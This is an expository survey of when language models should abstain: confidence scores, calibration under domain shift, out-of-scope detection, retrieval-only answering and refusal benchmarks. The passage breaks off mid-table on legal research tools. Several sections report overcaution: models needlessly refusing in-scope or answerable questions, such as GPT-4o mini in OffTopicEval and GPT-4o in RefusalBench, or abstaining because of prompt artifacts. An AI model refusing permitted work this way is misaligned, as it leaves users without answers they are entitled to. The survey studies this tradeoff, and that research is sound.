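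Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and components that favour abstaining in later ones. Even when a model eventually abstained, the push towards answering usually grew through the first 80% of its layers before later components reversed it. When a model wrongly answered, this correction came too late or was too weak.

Strengthening the later components by up to three times reduced attempts to answer unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%. But it also raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to about 42%, so it mostly made the models abstain more often. A small classifier that used the individual components decided correctly 12 percentage points more often than the models did, and its rate of needless abstention was only 13%. The components evidently carry useful information that the models lose when they add the components' effects together.

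Nguyen and colleagues' account seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues', in which abstention comes first and recognition suppresses it. The studies used different models, methods and questions, so both could be right. A model may recognize a person's name early but need more processing to notice that a passage lacks the answer. The commit–abstain study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the errors in an ordinary factual test.

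Semantic entropy did badly on these questions, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60 for the ten models, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for the classifier. A model can misread a passage the same way in every sample and give the same unsupported answer.

### The falsehood that a model repeats

The same weakness affects answerable questions. Suppose a model has learned from many web pages the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If it gives that answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, the best possible score. The correct answer about Canberra scored 0.80, so any threshold that released it would also release the myth.

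More samples measure the spread of a model's answers more precisely, but they don't test whether the answers are true. If a model invents a birthday, it will probably invent a different one next time, and the disagreement can reveal the error. But it will repeat a popular myth, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, so even a thousand samples wouldn't help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, and that consistent ones can escape any method based on agreement.

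The other scores have much the same problem. The myth has a high word probability because it appears so often in the training data, and the model's rating of the answer and its stated confidence depend on the same training. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B was better at detecting false answers they supplied than its own errors. On a standard scale where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong, it scored 1.67 on its own answers and 2.57 on the most plausible of the supplied ones. Its own errors are harder to detect because they are the wrong answers that were most plausible to the model.

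Confident errors are common, at least in small models. Asaria and colleagues used word probability to choose which questions a model should learn to decline. The models still answered 39% of all questions wrongly, mostly because their confidence had been too high for the method to flag the error (36% of all questions). A stricter threshold would have caught more of these errors but also rejected more right answers. The method also used the models' confident answers as training examples, so it taught them to repeat these errors.

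A model's probabilities can help identify some misconceptions. In Phalod's test on TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B often assigned a lower probability to a myth than to a fact, and its whole-option probability had an AUROC of 0.74. But to keep errors at or below 10%, it could answer only 12% of the questions.

A probe is trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong, which gives it the advantage of information from outside the model. For instance, it might learn that the model is often wrong about a certain subject even when its answers seem certain. But the probe can't distinguish a myth from a fact if both produce the same activations.

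A system can also compare the answers of several models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on unanswerable questions, agreement between different models gave a better AUROC than semantic entropy for nine of the ten models, though the AUROC never exceeded 0.76. However, models trained on much the same web pages can learn the same myths, such as the one about the Great Wall, and agree on a wrong answer.

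## Why does confidence fail on questions from outside the domain?

Developers choose a confidence threshold by checking a system's answers to questions they already have, but users then ask different ones. This difference, called *domain shift*, may lie in the subject, the wording or the accompanying documents. Accuracy usually falls on the new questions, as it did when IBM first tried the system behind Watson on a different test. Confidence usually falls too, but by less. If it fell to match accuracy, the system would abstain more often and its remaining answers would be about as reliable as before.

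### One threshold for two kinds of question

Suppose a system receives 100 familiar questions and 100 unfamiliar ones. If it answered them all, it would get 80 of the familiar questions and 40 of the unfamiliar ones right.

| Confidence | Familiar questions | Right | Unfamiliar questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 50 | 48 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 40 | 18 |
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 40 | 8 |

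A developer who has only the familiar questions and wants a risk of 10% would set the threshold at 0.6. The system then answers 80 familiar questions, 8 of them wrongly. At the same threshold, it answers 60 unfamiliar questions, 28 of them wrongly, for a risk of 47%. The risk for the whole mixture is 26%.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 would lower the risk to 11% but leave only 70 answers. It would withhold answers to familiar questions that are right 80% of the time, while releasing answers to unfamiliar questions that are right 70% of the time. Keeping the threshold at 0.6 and refusing every unfamiliar question would do better, with 80 answers and a risk of 10%. Domain shift therefore makes the old threshold too low, and it also causes some less accurate answers to rank above more accurate ones, which changing the threshold can't fix.

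Sometimes only the mix of question groups changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold meant to keep risk at or below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix, the risk for at least one group exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

### The study that defined the problem

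Kamath and colleagues set out the problem for question answering in 2020. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by picking a phrase from the passage. They then tested it on SQuAD and five other collections, in which all the questions were meant to be answerable.

| Test questions | Type | Accuracy at full coverage |
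|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia passages | 81% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with text from the web | 48% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia questions that require combining facts | 45% |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 43% |
| NewsQA | News articles | 40% |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues, with text from the web | 18% |

Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of the five other collections. The system's developers could not use any examples from that collection, but they had 2,000 from another of the five to represent unfamiliar questions that a developer can foresee. The results below are averages over the 20 possible pairings of collections, one for the test and one for the examples.

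The simplest confidence score was the model's own probability for its answer. When this was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a *calibrator*, a second program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it only seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the outside collection known in advance.

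| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% precision | Coverage at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Model's probability, after training the model on the foreign examples too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and foreign examples | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap to perfect ranking at 80% precision, and 18% at 90% precision. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 of the 7.8 percentage points, so most of the improvement did not depend on examples from outside the domain. Leaving out passage length cut coverage at 80% precision from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, and typical lengths differ between collections, so length also gives the calibrator some information about the domain.

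At 80% precision, the system answered roughly 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the out-of-domain questions when it used the model's own probabilities to decide when to answer. With the calibrator, it answered about 76% and 36%. The extra coverage came mainly from correct answers to SQuAD questions, which had been withheld because a strict threshold shared by both kinds of question was needed to keep out errors on out-of-domain questions.

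The calibrator had its greatest advantage over the model's own probabilities when SQuAD questions were mixed with questions from another collection. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from the other collection, it was barely better at ranking answers. The trouble therefore arose from using the model's probabilities to compare answers across collections.

Examples from other domains helped most when they resembled the new questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use text from the web, and examples from each helped with questions from the other. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. If developers can get examples from the new domain, retraining the model on them works better than training a calibrator. Adding unanswerable questions to the model's training data made almost no difference, which supports treating unanswerable questions as a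 separate problem.

Kamath and colleagues also tested a method that needs more computation but no examples from outside the domain. They ran the model 30 times with random parts of it switched off and averaged the probabilities. At 80% precision, this gave 57.5% coverage, slightly more than the calibrator. Feeding the results of these runs to the calibrator raised coverage to 60.0%.

The measured precision was also somewhat too low because the marking scheme rejected some acceptable answers. In one pairing, 62 of 100 highly confident "errors" were acceptable answers, often rejected because the model had picked a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the official one. In another pairing, 34 were acceptable.

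### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

SQuAD has a clear boundary, but current language models are trained on text about almost every subject. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that this blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar material. A question can still fall outside what a model has learned, for different reasons.

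One reason confidence fails on these questions is that they concern rare facts. *SimpleQA*, a set of hard factual questions, covers many such facts, whereas TriviaQA covers better-known ones. *CALIBER* (2026) gives results for the same 7-billion-parameter model on both.

| | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 5.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.59 |

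The model's average confidence fell only from about 90% to 77% while its accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, so it may have been overconfident at every level. Its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones also dropped close to chance, so a stricter confidence threshold would not help much. Even with perfect ranking, it could answer only about 6% of the SimpleQA questions at 80% precision.

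Confidence can also fail when a question is about something that happened after the model's training data ended. If a country has since changed its prime minister, the model may name the previous one with high probability, and do so in every repeated sample, because that answer used to be right. Testers can make sure material is new to a model by using news published after its training data ends, as *ELOQ* (2024) did for questions about supplied articles.

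A third case is private data, such as a company's unpublished prices or a customer's next appointment, which a model lacks unless someone gives it access to the records. Repeated sampling is more likely to detect an invented price than an outdated fact, just as it detects invented birthdays more easily than popular myths.

A developer knows in advance that the model lacks private data and information about recent events, and can write a rule that makes the system look up the answer or abstain. Rare facts are harder to handle with a rule because they occur in every subject, so the system has to estimate how likely it is to answer each question correctly.

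That judgement can be much better in one subject than in another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured ranking ability on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, using about 250 questions from each group of subjects. GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.82 for applied subjects and 0.78 for factual ones, but 0.54 for formal ones, which is within the margin of error of chance. The model got 84% of the formal questions right, but abstaining on its least confident answers to them would have removed only slightly more errors than abstaining at random.

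### Do thresholds and probes carry over?

How well a confidence threshold carries over to a new test can depend on whether that test is harder or easier than the one used to set it. *SCOPE* (2026) had language models judge which of two replies was better and abstain when unsure. Thresholds set for a 10% risk on an easy test gave a risk of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds set on harder tests were too cautious on the easy one, with risks of 3.5% to 6.7%, and those moved between tests of similar difficulty worked as intended. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found a milder effect for long factual texts, where thresholds chosen on one test kept the risk broadly near its target on another.

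The choice of confidence score can matter even when the scores rank answers equally well. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), thresholds based on a small model's highest option probability exceeded a 10% risk limit three times as often as those based on a trained score, although the two scores ranked errors almost identically. Calibration matters because a threshold only carries over to new questions if a given score corresponds to roughly the same chance of error as it did on the questions used to set the threshold.

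In the same experiments, setting separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the obvious remedy for the hypothetical mixture above, helped little. The threshold chosen for unfamiliar inputs was rarely stricter than the original. The developers had to choose it using stand-in data, as is usually the case, because they couldn't know beforehand which unfamiliar inputs the system would receive.

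Probes, the small classifiers that read a model's activations, have a similar weakness. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) scored them on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. They did well on questions like those in their training data, but as the questions became less similar, no method scored above 0.35 for a Llama model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well between collections in one domain but not consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes trained on data from different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders.

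Training more of the model seems to help confidence estimates transfer to new kinds of questions. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), a probe trained on multiple-choice questions transferred poorly to open-ended ones, whereas a confidence score that involved adjusting the model itself transferred well. Yang and colleagues found partial transfer when models decided whether to attempt a problem before answering it. Two small Qwen models at first chose to attempt all 722 programming problems, though they solved only 56% and 68% of them on the first try. After learning to assess themselves on mathematics or science alone, they attempted 83% to 92%. Their decisions matched their abilities better, but they were probably still not cautious enough.

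### Refuse the unfamiliar, or refuse likely errors?

Kamath and colleagues compared two ways to handle domain shift: refusing every question that looks out-of-domain, and refusing only when the answer is likely to be wrong. For the first, they trained a detector to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, using the same design and seven inputs as the calibrator, which predicts whether the answer is right. At 80% precision, using the detector's output as the confidence score gave 37.9% coverage, compared with 56.1% for the calibrator and 48.2% for the model's own probabilities.

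Part of the shortfall could come from mistakes in recognizing the domain, but even a perfect domain detector would do worse than the calibrator. It would answer all the SQuAD questions and nothing else, for 50% coverage at 81% precision, which is slightly better than using the model's own probabilities. It would also discard about 19 right answers for every 100 questions asked, because the model got 39% of the out-of-domain questions right. To reach 90% precision, it would need a second filter to catch errors on the SQuAD questions.

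These comparisons use one precision target for the whole mixture, which hides how unreliable the foreign answers were.

| Share of released answers that were right | SQuAD | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability, 80% precision overall | 92% | 58% |
| Calibrator, 80% precision overall | 89% | 60% |
| Model's probability, 90% precision overall | 97% | 71% |
| Calibrator, 90% precision overall | 94% | 72% |

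If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, an answer needs a 75% chance of being right to be worth giving. In all four rows, less than 75% of the foreign answers were right, so an operator with these penalties would have done better to refuse every foreign question than to release the answers chosen by either score. A much stricter threshold might have selected some foreign questions worth answering, but setting it properly requires graded answers from the foreign domain.

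Refusing questions from outside the domain makes the most sense when errors do serious harm and nobody can check the answers. A developer who has tested a medical assistant on questions about medicines knows its error rate on those questions, but not on questions about tax. Refusing to answer when the confidence score is low may prevent some of the errors on tax questions, but the developer can't tell how many. When errors do little harm, or when the model is likely to be right about most subjects, refusing by domain withholds too many correct answers.

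Some operators do not want a system to answer questions outside its domain, even when its answers would be right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for treatment advice, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional rules.

An operator who refuses questions by domain must decide which subjects to refuse. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) suggests separating the subjects the system should answer from those it needs active protection against answering, and leaving the rest in between. For a medical assistant, advice on tax fraud belongs in the protected group. Requests for poems are harmless, but an operator might add them to that group if they use too much computing capacity.

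### Assistants with a stated scope

Testing a narrow assistant means counting both missed refusals, where it answers a question outside its scope, and needless refusals, where it turns away a question within its scope.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, created CLINC150, a widely used test with 22,500 requests covering 150 tasks, such as moving money between accounts or checking whether rice is still safe to eat. Another 1,200 requests sound much like these but fit none of the tasks ("how are my sports teams doing"). For each request, the system has to pick the right task or recognize that none applies.

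Larson and colleagues tried three ways of recognizing out-of-scope requests. The first added a 151st category for them, the second set a threshold on the system's probability, and the third used a separate filter before choosing a task. With the threshold, BERT chose the right task for 96% of in-scope requests but recognized only 52% of out-of-scope ones. With the extra category, the figures were 97% and 40%, and the second rose to 59% after training on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100. The filter did no better. The system that recognized the most out-of-scope requests caught 66% of them, but it was less accurate on in-scope requests.

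In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test with two other models. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the tasks, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only a list of them. Claude recognized 86% of out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa recognized 58%. The counts below are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| Out of 5,500 requests | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
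|---|---|---|
| In scope, right task | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| In scope, wrong task | 169 | 328 |
| In scope, needlessly refused | 11 | 158 |
| Out of scope, refused | 581 | 856 |
| Out of scope, missed | 419 | 144 |
| Coverage | 89% | 82% |
| Risk | 12.0% | 10.5% |

Claude recognised out-of-scope requests better than RoBERTa, but this made less difference overall than one would expect from the headline figures. Claude gave 116 fewer wrong responses but also 306 fewer right ones, so it was the better choice only if an error did at least 2.6 times as much harm as a right response did good. Of the requests, 18% were out of scope, and a higher share would favour Claude. RoBERTa might also have caught more out-of-scope requests with a stricter threshold, so comparing the systems at one operating point each doesn't show which has the better tradeoff curve between coverage and error rate.

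Chatbot developers usually define the scope in written instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models instructions for 21 narrow assistants, such as those for banking and medical appointments. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, in English. The table shows some of the models, which newer versions have since replaced.

| Model | In-scope questions needlessly refused | Off-topic questions not refused |
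|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26.3% | 5.8% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were at opposite extremes, while GPT-5 made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o mini. The best models nearly solved this version of the task, but it was fairly easy. There were few borderline cases because three people had to agree that each in-scope question was in scope, and the off-topic questions were ordinary exam questions. When the off-topic questions were disguised as in-scope ones, most models refused far fewer of them.

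Many of the missed refusals were probably correct answers, since MMLU covers subjects these models know well. Lei and colleagues still count them as failures because they argue that a model that ignores an obvious limit can't be trusted with subtler ones. That is a reasonable concern for a bank, but counting failures this way doesn't measure how often the answers are wrong.

A reminder placed after the user's question, telling the model to focus on its original instructions, greatly improved the tradeoff for Llama-3.3 70B but made Gemma-3 27B refuse most of the questions it was meant to answer. Llama's missed refusals fell from 30.3% to 1.6%, while its needless refusals rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. Gemma's missed refusals fell from 5.8% to 2.6%, but its needless refusals rose from 26.3% to 62.9%.

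Offering a way to abstain can cause needless abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions. Three models then chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Without the option, they correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had chosen "Unknown", compared with 50% for guessing. Abstaining at 66% accuracy would be sensible if errors were harmful enough, but the harm from errors didn't drive these abstentions. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option made little difference.

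Developers can also train a model to stay within its scope. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training on examples worked best when the irrelevant requests were varied. Enough variety is hard to provide because developers can't foresee everything users will ask. Shaheen and Mendelson's method avoids this problem by learning only from in-scope text. It records which internal features tend to follow one another through a model's layers and flags text that departs from the pattern. Out-of-scope text was harder to detect when it had the same style and differed only in topic. With the smaller of two models, the method did badly on CLINC150, whose 150 narrow tasks activated many of the same features.

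A system can combine refusing by domain with refusing likely errors. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit data to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. A language model first checks whether a message is on topic. If it is, the assistant searches the archive's documentation. The assistant is instructed to say when the passages it finds are not enough to answer the question, and to refer the user to the support team. The topic check can turn away a question about cooking without any estimate of whether the model would get it right. The later instruction can catch questions about the archive that the documentation doesn't cover.

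## What is lost by answering only from retrieved documents?

The Protein Data Bank's assistant has a *retrieval-only design*, which means it may answer only with what a fixed collection of documents supports. This makes the model less likely to invent facts and lets the user check the source text. But the system covers fewer questions, because it must decline some that the model could have answered from memory. Several kinds of error also remain. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools that search a collection before answering, and found false or misleading statements in 17% to 33% of the responses (*Hallucination-Free?*).

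### From stored answers to cited prose

Suppose a company has an assistant for questions about its staff rules, and an employee asks, "How much leave do I get if I adopt a child?"

The strictest design returns only stored answers. Someone in the personnel department writes a list of questions and replies, and the program returns the reply to the listed question closest in meaning to the employee's. It can't invent a rule, because a person wrote every reply. It can still pick the wrong reply, such as the one about leave after a birth, and it can't answer questions the list doesn't cover.

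A less strict design searches the rules themselves and copies the words that answer the question, for example "sixteen weeks from the date of placement". It can answer anything the rules state outright. It fails if one paragraph gives adopting parents "the same leave as birth parents" and another gives the number of weeks, because no single quotation contains the answer.

The loosest design, a common form of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), gives the retrieved passages to a language model, which writes an answer in its own words and cites them. The model can combine the two paragraphs and work out the date on which the leave ends. However, only its instructions and any later check keep its sentences consistent with the passages it cites. PRECISE could match every word of a question to a table, column or value, but a paraphrase of ordinary text can't be proved correct in this way.

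### Where the answers are lost

With the loosest design, the employee's question can fail at four points:

1. The answer has to be in the collection. The rule on adoption may be in a letter to managers that nobody added.
2. The search has to find it. If the rule refers to "placement of a child" and never to adoption, a search for matching words will miss it.
3. The model has to judge the passages sufficient. It may find the paragraph on "the same leave as birth parents" and conclude that the number of weeks is missing.
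4. The system has to accept the draft. A program that checks citations may withhold "sixteen weeks" because the cited paragraph mentions only birth parents.

If 90% of questions get through each step, only 66% get through all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 95% per step the result is 81%, and at 80% it is 41%.

The system also answers some questions it shouldn't. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions when each step succeeds 90% of the time, assuming that when the right passage is missing, the model wrongly judges other passages sufficient 40% of the time. It also assumes that the final check stops half of the resulting answers.

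| After this step | Questions with the right passage | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the collection | 900 | 100 |
| The search finds it | 810 | 190 |
| The model judges the passages sufficient | 729 | 76 |
| The check accepts the answer | 656 | 38 |

The system answers 694 questions, for a coverage of 69%. Assuming an answer is correct exactly when it is based on the right passage, the risk is 5.5%. Without the final check, coverage would be 81% and the risk 9.4%, so the check removes about two correct answers for each wrong one.

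Better judgement in the last two steps can't raise the number of supported answers above 810, because the model doesn't have the right passage for the other questions. Adding documents raises this limit, but someone who can add documents to the collection can also make such a system refuse to answer.

Searching repeatedly can also find answers that a single search misses. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of a user who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. A system that searches once will give a partial answer or report that it found nothing, but one that can search again can look up the ID in the other database.

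Evidence from real questions suggests that the first two steps matter a great deal. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that a company's privacy policy didn't answer. Of those that were relevant and clearly worded, 95.7% were about something a reader could reasonably expect such a policy to contain. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions that a supplied Wikipedia article didn't answer. One group was plain factual questions whose answers were elsewhere on the web, but the search had failed to find them. A retrieval-only system should decline both kinds of question, but with a better collection or search it could answer many of them.

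### How researchers began testing for missing answers

Early tests of reading programs often didn't check whether a program could tell if a passage contained enough information to answer a question. In the original SQuAD, every passage contained the answer to its question, so a program could do well by choosing the phrase that seemed most closely related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passages didn't answer.

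Paid workers wrote the unanswerable questions to look like the answerable ones, and made sure that each passage contained a plausible wrong answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty that prohibited the hunting of certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the passage doesn't give. A program that looks for the name of a law near the right words will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

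On SQuAD 2.0, the best program scored 66.3 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. A program that never answered would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because almost half of the test questions had no answer. When programs and people wrongly answered these unanswerable questions, about half of their answers exactly matched a plausible but incorrect phrase in the passage.

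Scores depend heavily on how testers produce the unanswerable questions. On a separate set of development questions, the best program scored 67.6. It scored 83.0 when the unanswerable questions were ordinary ones paired with the wrong paragraph, and 89.6 when software had created them by swapping names, numbers and opposites. A system that recognizes irrelevant passages may therefore still fail when a passage is on the right subject but lacks the one fact needed, and search engines tend to return such passages.

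The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are artificial too, because their writers could see the passage and were trying to mislead a program, whereas the employee asking about adoption leave hasn't seen the rules. Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that 7% of a sample of these questions did have an answer in the passage.

### GopherCite and the verified quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the resulting pages to a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model writes a short answer followed by a supporting quotation from one of the pages. While the model is quoting, the software allows only tokens that continue the page's exact text, so the model can't invent a quotation.

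GopherCite produces up to 64 such answers to a question. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores each one. The system returns the highest-scoring answer, or "I don't know" if that score is below a threshold.

Raters counted an answer as good if it was a reasonable reply and the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reduced-coverage figures below are approximate, and the counts are calculated from the percentages.

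| | Short factual questions | Requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers at full coverage | 80% | 67% |
| Good answers at 70% coverage | 90% | 80% |
| Good answers per 100 questions, full and reduced coverage | 80 and 63 | 67 and 56 |
| Other answers per 100 questions, full and reduced coverage | 20 and 7 | 33 and 14 |

On the factual questions, abstaining lost 17 good answers and avoided 13 poor ones. On the requests for an explanation, it lost 11 good answers and avoided 19 poor ones, a much better tradeoff on the harder task. The second model's score also ranked answers better than the writing model's own probability did. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, and the margin of error at full coverage was 6 to 7 percentage points. For comparison, the raters approved 83.5% of the human-written answers to the factual questions.

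These ratings measure support, and a supported answer can be false. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers reasonable and supported, but only 22% both true and informative, compared with 21% for the original model, which cited nothing. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

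Menick and colleagues point out that the format itself encourages such answers. Hardly anyone has published a page stating that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so the system has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. The same problem arises with "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which can be inferred from the presidents' biographies together but not from any single sentence in them. A system that must support each answer with one short quotation has to abstain on such questions or use a misleading one, even if its collection contains all the facts.

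### What models do when the passages fall short

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated failures of search from failures of the model. They call a set of passages sufficient if it has enough information for a definite and plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements of sufficiency in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

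Musique is a test whose questions require combining two to four facts. The retrieved passages lacked enough information to answer 55.4% of the questions, so a system that relied only on those passages could have answered fewer than half.

Adding passages made the models abstain less, even though many of the passages lacked the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. The models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. They were right more often with sufficient passages, but when they failed, they still usually answered wrongly instead of abstaining, and better search can't remove those errors.

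Yet the leading models also gave right answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages, and a retrieval-only system gives up nearly all of these answers. The models could often answer from their training. Sometimes the passages supplied one fact the model lacked, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly. Some passages were also wrongly labeled insufficient.

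Joren and colleagues therefore used sufficiency as one piece of evidence rather than as a rule. They trained a simple formula to predict errors from the model's confidence and a yes-or-no label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient, and withheld answers with a high predicted chance of error. This raised the share of released answers that were right by up to 2–10% over using confidence alone at the same coverage, depending on the model and test. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% near 70% coverage on HotpotQA, the Wikipedia test that requires combining facts. The smaller Gemma 27B showed no gain on Musique. It got only 18% of those questions right, so its low confidence already identified most of the errors.

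Retrieved passages can also make models abstain more often. *MuninAI* tested a simple setup that retrieved five abstracts for each question about scientific literature and gave them to the model once. One Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 23% to 75%, and another's from 4% to 50%. When the abstracts didn't contain the requested value, the models treated it as unavailable and didn't try to answer from memory. Precision rose slightly, but coverage fell so far that the models gave fewer correct answers than they did without documents.

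The two results may be compatible. Without passages, Claude and Gemini abstained on most questions, while the Qwen models answered most of theirs. With passages, whether a model answered seems to have depended less on its usual tendency and more on its assessment of the text. The questions and instructions also differed, so the results don't show that adding documents generally makes a model more or less cautious.

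A developer can tell the model to abstain when the passages are insufficient, but this removes right answers along with wrong ones. In one condition of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), such an instruction reduced the coverage of several small models from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 46% had been right. Many of the others were nearly right but had been marked wrong under strict marking, so the real loss was probably greater.

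Some confidence scores fail when the retrieved documents conflict. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that combined agreement among repeated answers, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to choose one and repeat its answer consistently, and the filter released an answer in 7 of 10 such cases. With an instruction to abstain, the models declined to answer in all ten, but each also declined one of the ten questions that had a clear answer. The models are old and the samples tiny, but the same consistency lets a popular myth pass a test of agreement.

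### RefusalBench and flawed passages

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on deliberately flawed questions and passages. It started with questions that leading models could answer from the original passages. Language models then altered the question or the passage so that, for example, a necessary fact was missing, two statements contradicted each other, or the question assumed something false. Some alterations were slight enough that a model should still have answered.

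Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal score on single passages, at 73.0%, but its score fell to 36.1% on questions with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. The models wrongly answered less often than these scores suggest, because a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. Models often reported missing information when the problem was an ambiguity or a mismatch in the level of detail. The reason may not matter to an employee who gets no answer about adoption leave, but it would matter to someone maintaining the collection, because missing rules and contradictory rules need different fixes.

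On single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (correlation −0.78). Much of the difference between models was therefore in how cautious they were.

### Three legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have promised more than these experiments suggest is possible. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, advertised an assistant that answered from reliable sources or not at all. LexisNexis promised legal citations free of hallucinations, apparently meaning that the links led to real documents.

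In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They graded the responses by hand. An accurate response was correct and cited suitable authorities. A false response contained an incorrect statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim it was cited for. Incomplete responses were refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without the necessary citations. The last two rows below treat all incomplete responses as abstentions.

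| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
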